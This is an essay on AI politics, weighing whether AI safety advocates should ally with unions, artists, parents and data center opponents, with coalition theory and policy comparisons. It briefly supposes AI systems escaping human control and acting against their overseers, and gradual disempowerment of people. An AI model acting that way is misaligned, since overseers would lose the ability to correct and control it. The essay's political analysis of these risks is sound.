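# Opponents of Big Tech and AI Safety Regulation: Allies or Obstacles

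## Who the two sides are and what each asks for

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) companies comes from two broad groups. Many people object to what the companies do now or seem about to do, including training their systems on creative work without permission, replacing workers, exposing children to harmful chatbots, pushing up electricity bills, collecting personal information, and gathering economic and political power. A much smaller number worry mainly that an advanced AI system could escape human control or help someone cause mass death. Both groups want governments to restrain the companies, but not necessarily in the same ways. Their differences have practical consequences because lawmakers in the United States and the European Union are writing AI laws clause by clause.

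The *anti-big-tech publics* are loosely organized people and groups, with no common leadership, who oppose AI companies over jobs, art, children, privacy, local impacts or corporate power. *Safety advocates* are people and organizations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. Existential harm means harm on the scale of human extinction.

### The anti-big-tech publics

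Artists, writers and journalists have sued AI companies for using their work without permission. Performers and screenwriters share that complaint and also fear being replaced. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and writers won a ban on studios using generative AI to replace them. Workers in other industries also fear being replaced, and they dislike software that lets managers watch them more closely.

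Parents and child safety campaigners worry about chatbots that show teenagers inappropriate material or worsen their mental health. People who live near data centers, the facilities that train and run AI models, complain about water, electricity rates, noise and the loss of countryside. According to Understanding AI, the water complaint is greatly exaggerated and the electricity complaint is largely fair. Privacy and antitrust campaigners object to the firms themselves because of how much they know and own. Zephyr Teachout, a scholar of monopoly power, wants states to keep using liability, antitrust and common law against AI companies, and fears preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. "We do not need a national framework for AI. Of any kind," Teachout wrote in a post that The Nation quoted.

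Populist politicians at both ends of the spectrum draw on all of this. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, points out that the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis, have both become leading opponents of data center construction, and that the Republican senators Josh Hawley, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn want tougher AI regulation than their own president does. The two wings can be hard to tell apart on corporate power. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) presents a warning from Hawley about "a concentration of capital, information, and political power" alongside a nearly interchangeable one from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

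Sorting people by grievance makes them look more separate than they are. In late 2025 Lissner, a foreign policy scholar, convened more than 300 Americans to talk about their country's role in the world and found that they wanted to talk about AI. Their concerns included children, misinformation, inequality, jobs, schooling, electricity bills and noise from nearby data centers. Her account suggests that one person often holds several of these worries, but it is an opinion article about invited participants, so it doesn't show how common any one worry is.

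These publics lack an organization. In ZNetwork's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists*, Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, two academics critical of the industry, argue that a teacher who doubts that AI helps pupils learn has little specific in common with a novelist suing over copyright, and that a town fighting a data center is making a different argument from a worker afraid of automation. Their immediate aim was to stop governments from lumping these people together as "anti-tech" extremists, but observers with other aims describe the same lack of unity. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting a data center and researchers writing about superhuman machines. On September 28, 2026, Common Dreams' *Wanted* was still calling for somebody to organize a political movement against "AI oligarchs".

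The publics are "decentralized" in that, as a whole, they have no membership, leader or agreed list of demands. Some parts are very well organized. SAG-AFTRA, for example, has members, officers and a contract to bargain over. But even a strong union may have no settled AI policy. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labor, told Understanding AI that he doubted the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, could say clearly what it wanted. The New Republic calls the lack of an organized response among workers more widely "conspicuous".

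This is awkward for anyone seeking an alliance. Nobody speaks for the whole group, so nobody can promise its support, and a company or legislature can satisfy one part of it without settling anything with the others.

### Safety advocates and accountability groups

Safety advocates are fewer and know one another better. On March 21, 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI describes as the largest AI safety protest in US history. Six months earlier, hundreds had attended a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, to object to one data center. Some safety advocates are hopeful about the wider opposition because of numbers like these.

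Safety advocates disagree considerably about remedies. Most have historically played what Transformer calls an "inside game" of technical research, jobs at AI companies, government posts and quiet persuasion. The resulting laws mostly require openness and testing. For example, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the EU AI Act's transparency rules and its requirements for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Advocates who favor this approach will tolerate companies building ever more powerful models, provided that outsiders can see what the companies are doing about the dangers.

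Others want the work to slow down or stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and several other researchers drafted *AI 2040* in July 2026. According to Shaastra's summary, the plan calls for governments and large technology companies to cooperate in delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 so that safety research can catch up. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, the campaign group PauseAI wants to halt development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, until effective regulation exists. Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco march, has asked that each company commit to stopping if all the others stop.

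The most far-reaching demand is a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks from technology, called for one in a statement published in late 2025, and has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in is unusual for safety advocates. Taken literally, it would keep the ban in place for as long as the public disliked the idea of superintelligence, even if every researcher were satisfied, and the public might dislike it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

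*Accountability groups* are distinct from both sides. They are professional organizations and researchers who focus on present harms and corporate power, such as the AI Now Institute in the United States and European Digital Rights (EDRi) in Brussels. AI Now's *Artificial Power* describes the danger as a small set of "tech oligarchs" who use AI to justify devaluing human labor and redirecting energy infrastructure to their own needs. That is close to what many protesters feel. But AI Now's positions are worked out by professional researchers, so its report is weak evidence of what a novelist or a homeowner in Michigan would accept in a bill.

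Accountability researchers and safety advocates have an older dispute, usually labeled "AI ethics" against "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of it to one factual disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control, but notes that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals.

Some individuals cross these lines, and Sanders has crossed all of them. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. In April, as Common Dreams reported, he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI. By September, he and Representative Greg Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence,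 according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders holds all these positions, but it is much less certain that people who support one of them will work for the rest.

### The policy instruments

Much of the argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, which laws usually define by the computing power used in training or by the developer's revenue. A *frontier safety law* requires the developers of these models to publish, follow or audit plans against catastrophic harm. The table compares this kind of law with the other main demands. The last column covers only the direct effect on frontier development, not possible effects on public opinion or later laws.

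| Instrument | Who asks for it | What it would do to frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety law | Safety advocates; SAG-AFTRA endorsed one in California | Development continues, with published or audited safety plans |
| Liability | Antitrust campaigners and parents; some safety advocates | Training stays legal, but developers pay more when their systems cause harm |
| Training-data disclosure and copyright | Artists, writers, journalists | Makes data more expensive and some of it unusable; sets no limit on capability |
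| Workplace AI rules | Unions | Restrict what employers do with AI; reach developers only through lower sales |
| Child safety rules | Parents, state attorneys general, politicians of both parties | Change the products that minors use; mostly leave the underlying model alone |
| Data center moratorium | Neighbors of proposed sites; Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez; legislators in about a dozen states | Delays new computing capacity or moves it elsewhere |
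| Development pause | PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and other safety advocates; Sanders and Casar | Stops work on the most advanced systems until set conditions hold |

Only the pause acts directly on what safety advocates fear most. Most of the publics' demands would leave a laboratory free to train a more powerful model next year, as long as it paid for its data and kept children away from the chatbot. These demands address other problems, so a union can win everything it asks for without making a safety advocate feel any safer. Likewise, a law requiring audits against engineered pandemics doesn't help illustrators.

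The data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building the facilities, is the hardest row to fill in. (The AI industry has sought a very different "moratorium", on states making or enforcing AI laws.) Frontier models need a lot of computing power, so blocking data centers ought to slow their development. Brookings, using figures from the tracking project Data Center Watch, reports that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But delayed projects may still be built, and developers can go elsewhere. Understanding AI reports that one developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then put forward a similar one a hundred miles to the north. OpenAI has announced a very large site in the United Arab Emirates. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) argues that the companies can override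 protest where a site really matters to them and absorb the loss of many others. A national ban would be harder to avoid than a township's, but companies could still build in other countries.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill uses its moratorium partly as leverage, since building can't resume until AI legislation passes. In Understanding AI's reading, the moratorium would give neighbors immediate relief and give advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights more influence over that legislation.

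### Three tests of convergence

Two groups *converge* when both support, or both oppose, the same provision of the same bill. They *split* when one opposes, ignores or trades away a provision that the other wants. Neither shared hostility to AI companies nor general support for "regulation" counts as convergence. Three tests help to grade the strength of the evidence for convergence.

The signature test, which asks whether both sides have signed the same text, is the easiest to pass. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) passes easily. Its endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, parents' groups and religious organizations, as well as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. But signing requires little of a group, and drafters can broaden a text until everyone can agree to it. For example, when the Future of Life Institute announced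 its superintelligence statement, its list of concerns began with economic displacement and ended with human extinction.

A provision passes the spending test if both sides commit money or votes to it. Budgets are limited, so spending reveals priorities that a signature can hide. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 endorsement of SB 1047, the California frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, falls between the two tests, since a union uses up some political capital when it lobbies on a bill outside its core business. The two sides can also back opposing candidates, even when they speak of a common cause. In a 2026 Democratic primary in North Carolina, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, while Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam. Candidates hold many positions, so the race doesn't prove that the two sides disagree on any AI provision.

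The hardest test is the separate-deal test, which an alliance passes if neither side leaves when someone offers that side alone what it wants. For example, Congress might offer safety advocates a strong federal frontier safety law that also overrides state rules on child safety and hiring software. Or AI companies might offer performers generous licensing terms if their union stops supporting audits. An alliance that survives such an offer is much more valuable than one that has never faced one. Most alliances haven't, so the lack of a result on this test is weak evidence either way.

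### Bootleggers, Baptists and advocacy coalitions

Political scientists and economists have long studied why very different groups back the same law. Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors one day a week. Regulators were also content because the laws were easy to administer.

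In debates about AI, people usually use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to suggest that the companies are the bootleggers and profit from safety rules. But the idea also covers alliances in which neither side is profiteering. A musician and a person afraid of human extinction, for example, can want the same disclosure requirement for unrelated reasons. Yandle's example also suggests that agreement on one provision is a poor guide to agreement on the next. A Baptist who went on to demand raids on illegal stills would have immediately lost the bootlegger's support.

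The *advocacy coalition framework*, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, puts much more weight on belief. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define a coalition as actors who share "policy core beliefs" and coordinate their behavior to a nontrivial degree. The framework sorts beliefs into three layers: deep core beliefs, which are general values; policy core beliefs, which concern one field of policy, such as how serious a problem is and what causes it; and secondary beliefs, which concern narrower matters, such as the details of particular measures. It predicts that people will give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in the policy core, and that allies and opponents on major controversies will stay the same for a decade or so. Coordination can be weak, as when groups share information or adjust their plans to suit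 one another, or strong, as when they make and carry out plans together.

On this account, a lasting alliance over AI looks doubtful, because the two sides often disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity. That is a belief about the nature of the problem, so it belongs in the policy core. Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". On a more hopeful reading, both sides share the core belief that a few companies hold too much unaccountable power, and everything else is secondary. We can't tell in advance from the framework which reading is right.

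One of the better tests of the advocacy coalition framework is Zafonte and Sabatier's *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (2004), which analyzed organizations' testimony on car pollution from 1963 to 1989. Coalitions stayed fairly stable, even through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the elections of 1980, but the data gave little support to the claim that broad beliefs outlast narrow ones. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, is harsher and judges the framework largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses fairly trivial. The framework is probably safer to use as a list of things to look for than as a forecast.

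In the same fight over car exhaust, the United Auto Workers sided with General Motors. Rector's *The Spirit of Black Lake* recounts how the union's leaders formed coalitions with civil rights and environmental groups during the 1970s and pressed for policies to reduce both pollution and unemployment. Yet in June 1977 the union lobbied Congress alongside the company to delay and weaken exhaust standards. Leonard Woodcock, who had just stepped down as the union's president, said the standards would cost jobs. In *An Unhealthy Alliance Perhaps?*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that the union's influence helped win the vote in the House of Representatives. Nader was a furious partisan in the matter, but the union's position was public. On June 16, 1977, Woodcock's successor, Douglas Fraser, reversed the union's position on a different rule and supported mandatory passive restraints,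 which protect passengers in a crash without their having to buckle up.

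## The case for safety advocates joining the wider opposition to AI companies

A group that can't win alone may still benefit from an ally that changes sides from one rule to the next, as the United Auto Workers did. Some safety advocates have decided that they can't win alone. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, says that colleagues who refuse to take up more popular causes are "not getting anywhere". He and two other campaigners argue for a broader movement in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for people outside the field). One of them, Alex McCoy, is a progressive organizer who led the left-wing coalition at Humans First, a campaign group that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety incubated, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The other, Akshyae Singh,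 co-founded The Frame, which trains people to make online videos about AI safety.

### Money, votes and turnout

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. Safety advocates can't match that, and McCoy doesn't expect good arguments to make up the difference. He thinks they need allies with power of their own, meaning groups with votes, active members and reasons to be angry now. He says that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, that organized constituencies will shape the result, and that safety advocates' concerns "will be left out" if they stay out of politics.

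Warnings about extinction have drawn small crowds. Earlier AI safety protests in the United States had attracted about 25 people, according to Understanding AI, and the San Francisco march did better partly because Trazzi left the details of a pause vague. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

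The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade many people. Participants also didn't have to take any action. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a problem for anyone counting on worried workers to protest. Two authors also work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety, and the result favors their approach. The finding that messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk may be more useful to safety advocates than the ranking of jobs and children. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people, so a law against AI-assisted weapons might attract supporters who wouldn't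 back a law against extinction.

Sherman wants safety advocates to talk to people about the worries they already have. Transformer gives the example of a hypothetical family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a teenager spends unsupervised time on ChatGPT, an older child wants to leave college for construction work, and a data center is going up behind the local school. Sherman would have neighbors talk to each of them about what bothers them. He calls these subjects "side roads" because his goal is still to prevent extinction. He thinks legislation isn't the only way to do that, since customers, workers and investors can all hurt a company directly and "make unsafe AI bad for business".

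McCoy would put the people AI has already harmed at the center, because they will fight hardest. Singh's reason is less tactical. He grew up in India and doesn't believe that a field with so few people like him will find solutions that benefit him. One of Transformer's readers objected that extinction would affect everyone as badly as possible, so no group is "most impacted". That is true, but it also helps explain why extinction is hard to organize around, since a danger everyone shares gives no particular group a reason to get involved.

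The alliance would also have to cross party lines. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". They had endorsed the same declaration, though that is the easiest test of agreement. Another Transformer reader, who supports public campaigning, warned that McCoy and Sherman's approach could turn AI safety into one more left-wing cause, and that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't influence a right-wing administration.

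Transformer also suggests that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence one might have expected. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk. The case is an awkward example for the argument, because the suspect had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, an established campaign that condemned the attack. Populist language also carries risks. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

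### Whether the worries are continuous

An alliance would be stronger if both sides feared the same thing, and McCoy thinks they do. He describes the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centers as "symptoms" of one underlying problem, a set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody and want enormous power. Transformer goes further and calls loss of control and gradual disempowerment "natural extensions" of concentrated power and job loss. Gradual disempowerment means people lose influence over the world bit by bit, without any AI system suddenly seizing it.

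Transformer asserts a link from job loss to gradual disempowerment without arguing for it, but the missing steps are fairly easy to supply. Employers and governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need their work and their taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and a government could fund and run itself with much less help from its citizens. People would then find it harder to correct later problems. By this reasoning, an animator who loses work to AI is experiencing an early stage of the disempowerment that safety advocates fear. But the argument holds only if AI replaces most workers, and a law that protects animators might do nothing to stop that.

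The link from unaccountable companies to loss of control is weaker. As the reader who objected to "most impacted" also pointed out, in a loss-of-control scenario an AI system acts against its overseers. That could happen in a government laboratory as well as in a company. Unaccountable companies may well make it more likely, since nobody can force them to slow down or test more carefully. This is a good reason to think that outside control of the companies would help with both problems, but the two remain separate. Some remedies for corporate power could make loss of control more likely. For example, splitting one large AI company into three would reduce its power but add two competitors to the race.

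Safety advocates and other opponents of AI companies can use the same words for different concerns. In *The fight against AI datacenters is important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They are worried about companies exploiting the public and manipulating politics, and a reader could agree with all of this while thinking that AI will never escape human control.

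Trippenbach and colleagues make a more careful argument for a connection, based on legislation. Their example is the public reaction to teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots. Legislators who want to prevent more deaths might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, which brought together separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security. They admit that the process isn't automatic and that politicians might stop at age restrictions.

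Even if politicians went further, the tests would differ from the ones safety advocates want. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns very little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. The legal power to demand tests would carry over, and so would a staff that knows how to run them. Both are valuable, but safety advocates would still need a second campaign to get their own tests.

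### The publics will act anyway

Other people favor an alliance because they think staying out would be worse. In December 2022, after artists protested against AI images on the website ArtStation, *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (Barnett, 2022) warned safety advocates against backing policies that weren't designed to make AI safer. Minh Nguyen, who had organized climate protests, replied that angry people would press for laws whether or not safety advocates joined them. If safety advocates stayed away, Nguyen wrote, "they get bad policies passed without our input". Nguyen suggested finding a decent policy proposal, explaining to the artists how it would solve their problem, and seeing who agreed. If half said no, safety advocates could work with the other half.

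John Maxwell, another commenter, thought the artists had decent odds of success even if safety advocates opposed them. He also thought that a coalition that passes one regulation will find the next one easier. As an example of a proposal that might suit both sides, he suggested that AI art companies pay a license fee to any artist in their training data who signed up for it. Artists would get some income, and the companies would have less profit and so less reason to hurry. On the forum LessWrong, where Barnett also published the post, a commenter called scasper pointed out that allying with a group for specific purposes doesn't mean adopting its agenda. Lauro Langosco proposed pushing only for the interests that both sides share.

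Nguyen was right that opposition to AI would grow, although it took a while. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence (2025) still judged people "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", with grievances too fragmented to produce a movement. By the following spring, Transformer cited an NBC News poll in which voters gave AI a worse net rating than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the populist movement "is happening regardless" and asks only whether reformers can put it to good use.

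However, a group strong enough to pass laws by itself has little need of anyone else's proposals. Safety advocates would have to join before the opposition settles on its demands, or offer something useful, such as money or people who can draft a bill. Experienced go-betweens may help, such as Wes McEnany, the Future of Life Institute's labor outreach and coalition builder, who spent more than a decade organizing healthcare workers and later worked on labor policy for a Senate committee. Without such people, contact can go badly. After a joint protest in Britain by PauseAI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug, a programmer who fears that AI will cause human extinction told Understanding AI that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb".

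### Local resistance as leverage

Left-wing campaigners have their own reasons for wanting a broad opposition, which don't depend on extinction. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* describes a data center moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI, rather than as the final goal. The writer and organizer Astra Taylor, who made a similar case in The Guardian with Saul Levin, explained how the leverage works in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Ordinary people can't call the president or spend millions of dollars on influence, but AI companies need data centers, and the people who live where they are built can meet, protest and refuse. Taylor calls data centers "local chokepoints". She hopes the Democratic Party will use the resulting pressure to propose regulation, a jobs guarantee and a requirement to tie AI to green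 energy.

Taylor and Levin were answering another writer on the left, Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability. Buck's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, 2026) argued that moratoria wouldn't bring democratic control. She expects moratoria to push the environmental burdens onto places with weaker rules, and would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor replied that she likes the idea of democratic governance but that nobody gets it without leverage. Her reply is reasonable, but a moratorium gives less leverage over companies that can build elsewhere, as Buck expects them to do.

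The leverage may not go toward limiting how capable AI becomes, since neither the measures Taylor listed nor most of the public's demands would do that. Taylor did say that AI was "maybe a human elimination machine", but she was talking about software that impersonates people and replaces friends and companions. If McCoy is right about who shapes legislation, safety advocates who want limits on AI's capabilities need to join the coalition before the bargaining begins.

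### What should happen if they are right

These are claims about how politics works, so events can count for or against them.

- Bills that begin with an everyday harm should grow. A law prompted by chatbots and teenagers should come to include testing, audits or liability rules that legislators then extend to catastrophic risks. If most such laws stop at age checks and parental controls, Trippenbach and colleagues were too hopeful.
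- Frontier safety bills should fare better against industry lobbying when unions, parents or artists work for them than when safety advocates work alone. There are few bills to compare, and governors and legislatures differ, so this will be hard to judge.
- Groups that hear a workable safety proposal should often accept it, as Nguyen expected. SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of SB 1047 is one example, but Nguyen's argument needs many more.
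- Provisions on catastrophic risk should survive negotiation. A coalition that regularly gives them up first would be using safety advocates' support without returning it.
- Communities that block data centers should win concessions about AI itself. If they mostly win cheaper electricity and quieter cooling fans, they had leverage, but not over AI development.
- People who worry about jobs or corporate power should be more willing than others to restrict the most advanced AI. If they aren't, the worries are less continuous than McCoy thinks.

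## The case for safety advocates keeping their distance

A broad alliance helps safety advocates only if it passes laws that reduce the risks they care about. Barnett, whose 2022 post drew Nguyen's reply, doubted that it would. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about AI politics, has since argued that even a movement founded by safety advocates would soon stop serving them. Neither man opposes regulation. Barnett was sympathetic to delaying AI for safety, and he didn't much mind advocates telling the protesting artists that they also wanted a delay, for other reasons. But he objected to helping the artists pass their own policies.

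### Blocking the wrong input

Barnett thinks it is a mistake to treat AI progress as a single quantity and welcome whatever slows it down. Progress has several inputs, mainly computing power (compute), data and better algorithms, and a law that restricts one of them leaves companies free to improve the others. The kind of AI they build then depends on which input the law restricts, and Barnett expects some kinds to be easier to align, meaning easier to make behave as people intend. The choice of restriction could therefore matter more than the length of the delay. Artists who want to protect their incomes have no reason to choose restrictions with alignment in mind, so their proposals would help only by coincidence.

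His example is a copyright law that would let companies train commercial models only on very freely licensed material, such as works in the public domain. American copyright on old books generally lasts 95 years, so most of the books in the training data would date from 1930 or earlier, and talking to the model might feel like talking to somebody from that time. The more serious harm would be to safety research. Companies can generally get any data they think will help with alignment today, unless it is private, but under this law they often couldn't. Even most writing about AI safety would be off limits without a suitable license, while chips and algorithms would keep improving.

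The example is extreme, though this weakens the example more than the principle behind it. Federal government documents enter the public domain as soon as they appear, many living authors license their work freely, and a company could pay people to write whatever its safety researchers needed. A realistic law would probably let companies buy licenses, which would make data more expensive without cutting it off.

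Barnett adds that bad rules last because replacing a regulatory system is much harder than choosing a good one at the start. He would therefore accept a law as "better than nothing" only if safety advocates were never going to get another chance. He also mentions the danger of an *overhang*, though his argument doesn't depend on it. In an overhang, companies build up one input while a law restricts another, then advance very suddenly when the restriction ends.

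Barnett's principle allows some popular demands. People who fight data centers are restricting compute, which many safety advocates also want to do because large computing facilities are hard to hide. These opponents may have picked the right input to restrict for unrelated reasons, including a worry about water that the writer Andy Masley, among others, considers greatly overblown.

Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), argues that a ban in one country would be worse than no ban, because chips, money and engineers would move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. Many supporters of a pause accept this and want an enforceable treaty. Leicht expects politicians to pass the popular domestic pause before an election and leave the treaty for later. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) replies that the national security establishment would strongly oppose a one-sided pause, and that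 the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht responded that this assumes officials strong enough to hold up a popular law for months or years of negotiation, yet too weak or too uninterested to kill it.

Barnett allowed one exception. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, he wrote, helping "vaguely friendly groups" to pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". In 2022, he thought it was probably further away. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It also reported a survey of more than 150 economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters, most of whom expected AI to be significantly more capable by 2030. Neither forecast exactly matches what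 Barnett meant by "very powerful", but his condition probably holds now.

His conclusion only partly follows. It matters less that a bad law lasts if the dangerous systems arrive before anyone would have replaced it. But Barnett also assumed that safety advocates would have little else to try, and Leicht thinks work on transparency and safety reporting rules is "going pretty well". Short timelines also favor restrictions that take effect quickly. A copyright law that courts spent four years interpreting would come too late to slow anything, so the exception makes a better case for joining data center opponents than artists.

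### A movement with changing demands

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) is about organizations more than laws. It appeared in September 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Leicht thinks people join movements because of vague ideas and specific demands, and judge a movement by whether it wins those demands. If the leaders change the demands, supporters feel betrayed and the movement may split.

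He thinks good safety policy has to keep changing because the technology does. A movement might once have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for models whose training took more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations. He thinks both demands were unworkable by 2025. Leicht's *A Moving Target* (2025) describes the same problem with the EU AI Act. Its drafters first focused on finished systems and their uses, then added thresholds based on training compute when powerful general-purpose models appeared. Developers then found they could improve results by letting models compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure. A mass movement would struggle to adjust to changes like this, though a small circle of experts can.

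Leicht draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different motives behind one demand. He doubts that anyone could have moved them on to another demand, since the UK Independence Party did badly after the referendum. A commenter on his essay disagreed, pointing out that less than a decade later the same coalition had come together again under the same leader, still talking about migration and control, and now claiming that elites had "thwarted" Brexit. A pause movement could likewise keep enlarging its goals and blame AI elites for each failure. The commenter's reading of Brexit seems better, but it offers safety advocates little comfort because, as the commenter acknowledged, the movement would survive without becoming any better at choosing policies.

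Some safety advocates also have a fixed demand now. Leicht argued that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU, and that its usual requests, such as whistleblower protection, were too small to rouse a crowd. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence. That demand doesn't need rewriting whenever training methods change, although a legislature would still have to define superintelligence.

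A ban would also ease the next problem Leicht raises, which is that nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone can check whether fewer people are dying. AI safety has no comparable measure. Some apparent victories may even make things worse, as when a company stops releasing its strongest models but keeps using them internally, where outsiders can't easily watch. Leicht expects supporters who see no progress to drift toward causes where they can see some. People who want a ban can at least check whether companies are still training more powerful models.

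### Capture by more popular causes

Many people would join an AI safety movement out of hostility to large corporations and worries about discrimination, the environment and inequality, so their support could easily shift to those causes. Leicht fears movement capture, in which the more popular aims of those who join a campaign displace its original aim. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) similarly predicts that most people involved in AI politics will care less about AI than about how it affects the beliefs and agendas they already have.

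The data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is an early test. Transformer called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind it. When the bill was announced, Sanders spoke at length about existential risk, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Safety advocates did get an export restriction into the text. According to a summary from Sanders's office, the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect workers and the environment and guard humanity against existential risks. Since the bill has almost no chance of passing, nobody has yet had to decide which of those protections to give up.

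Leicht gave a more specific example in an August 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. He thinks that if unemployment reached 10 percent and voters blamed AI, they would demand limits on deployment, because they would be upset that AI systems were suddenly everywhere. Companies could comply and keep building better models for internal use. That would give workers what they wanted, but safety advocates would face the same danger with less chance of seeing it coming. This is probably his best argument, because it holds even if everyone behaves well and every campaign succeeds.

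It also fits Leicht's distinction between stopping a law and writing one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he describes opponents ranging from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, who only had to agree that they disliked the proposal. They had much less in common on what Congress should do instead.

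Like Nguyen, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* wants safety advocates to steer a movement that will happen anyway. It also finds Leicht's fear implausibly specific, since it requires safety advocates to have just enough power to make a pause popular but too little to affect its terms. In his response, Leicht accepts that the movement will happen regardless, but he expects safety advocates to damage the standing of their own cause, which takes much less power than rewriting a bill. The disagreement then depends on how much influence safety advocates need over the movement. Some would welcome any slowdown, and they might get one as junior partners. Advocates who think that only a treaty and limits on internal development would help have much more reason to listen to Leicht.

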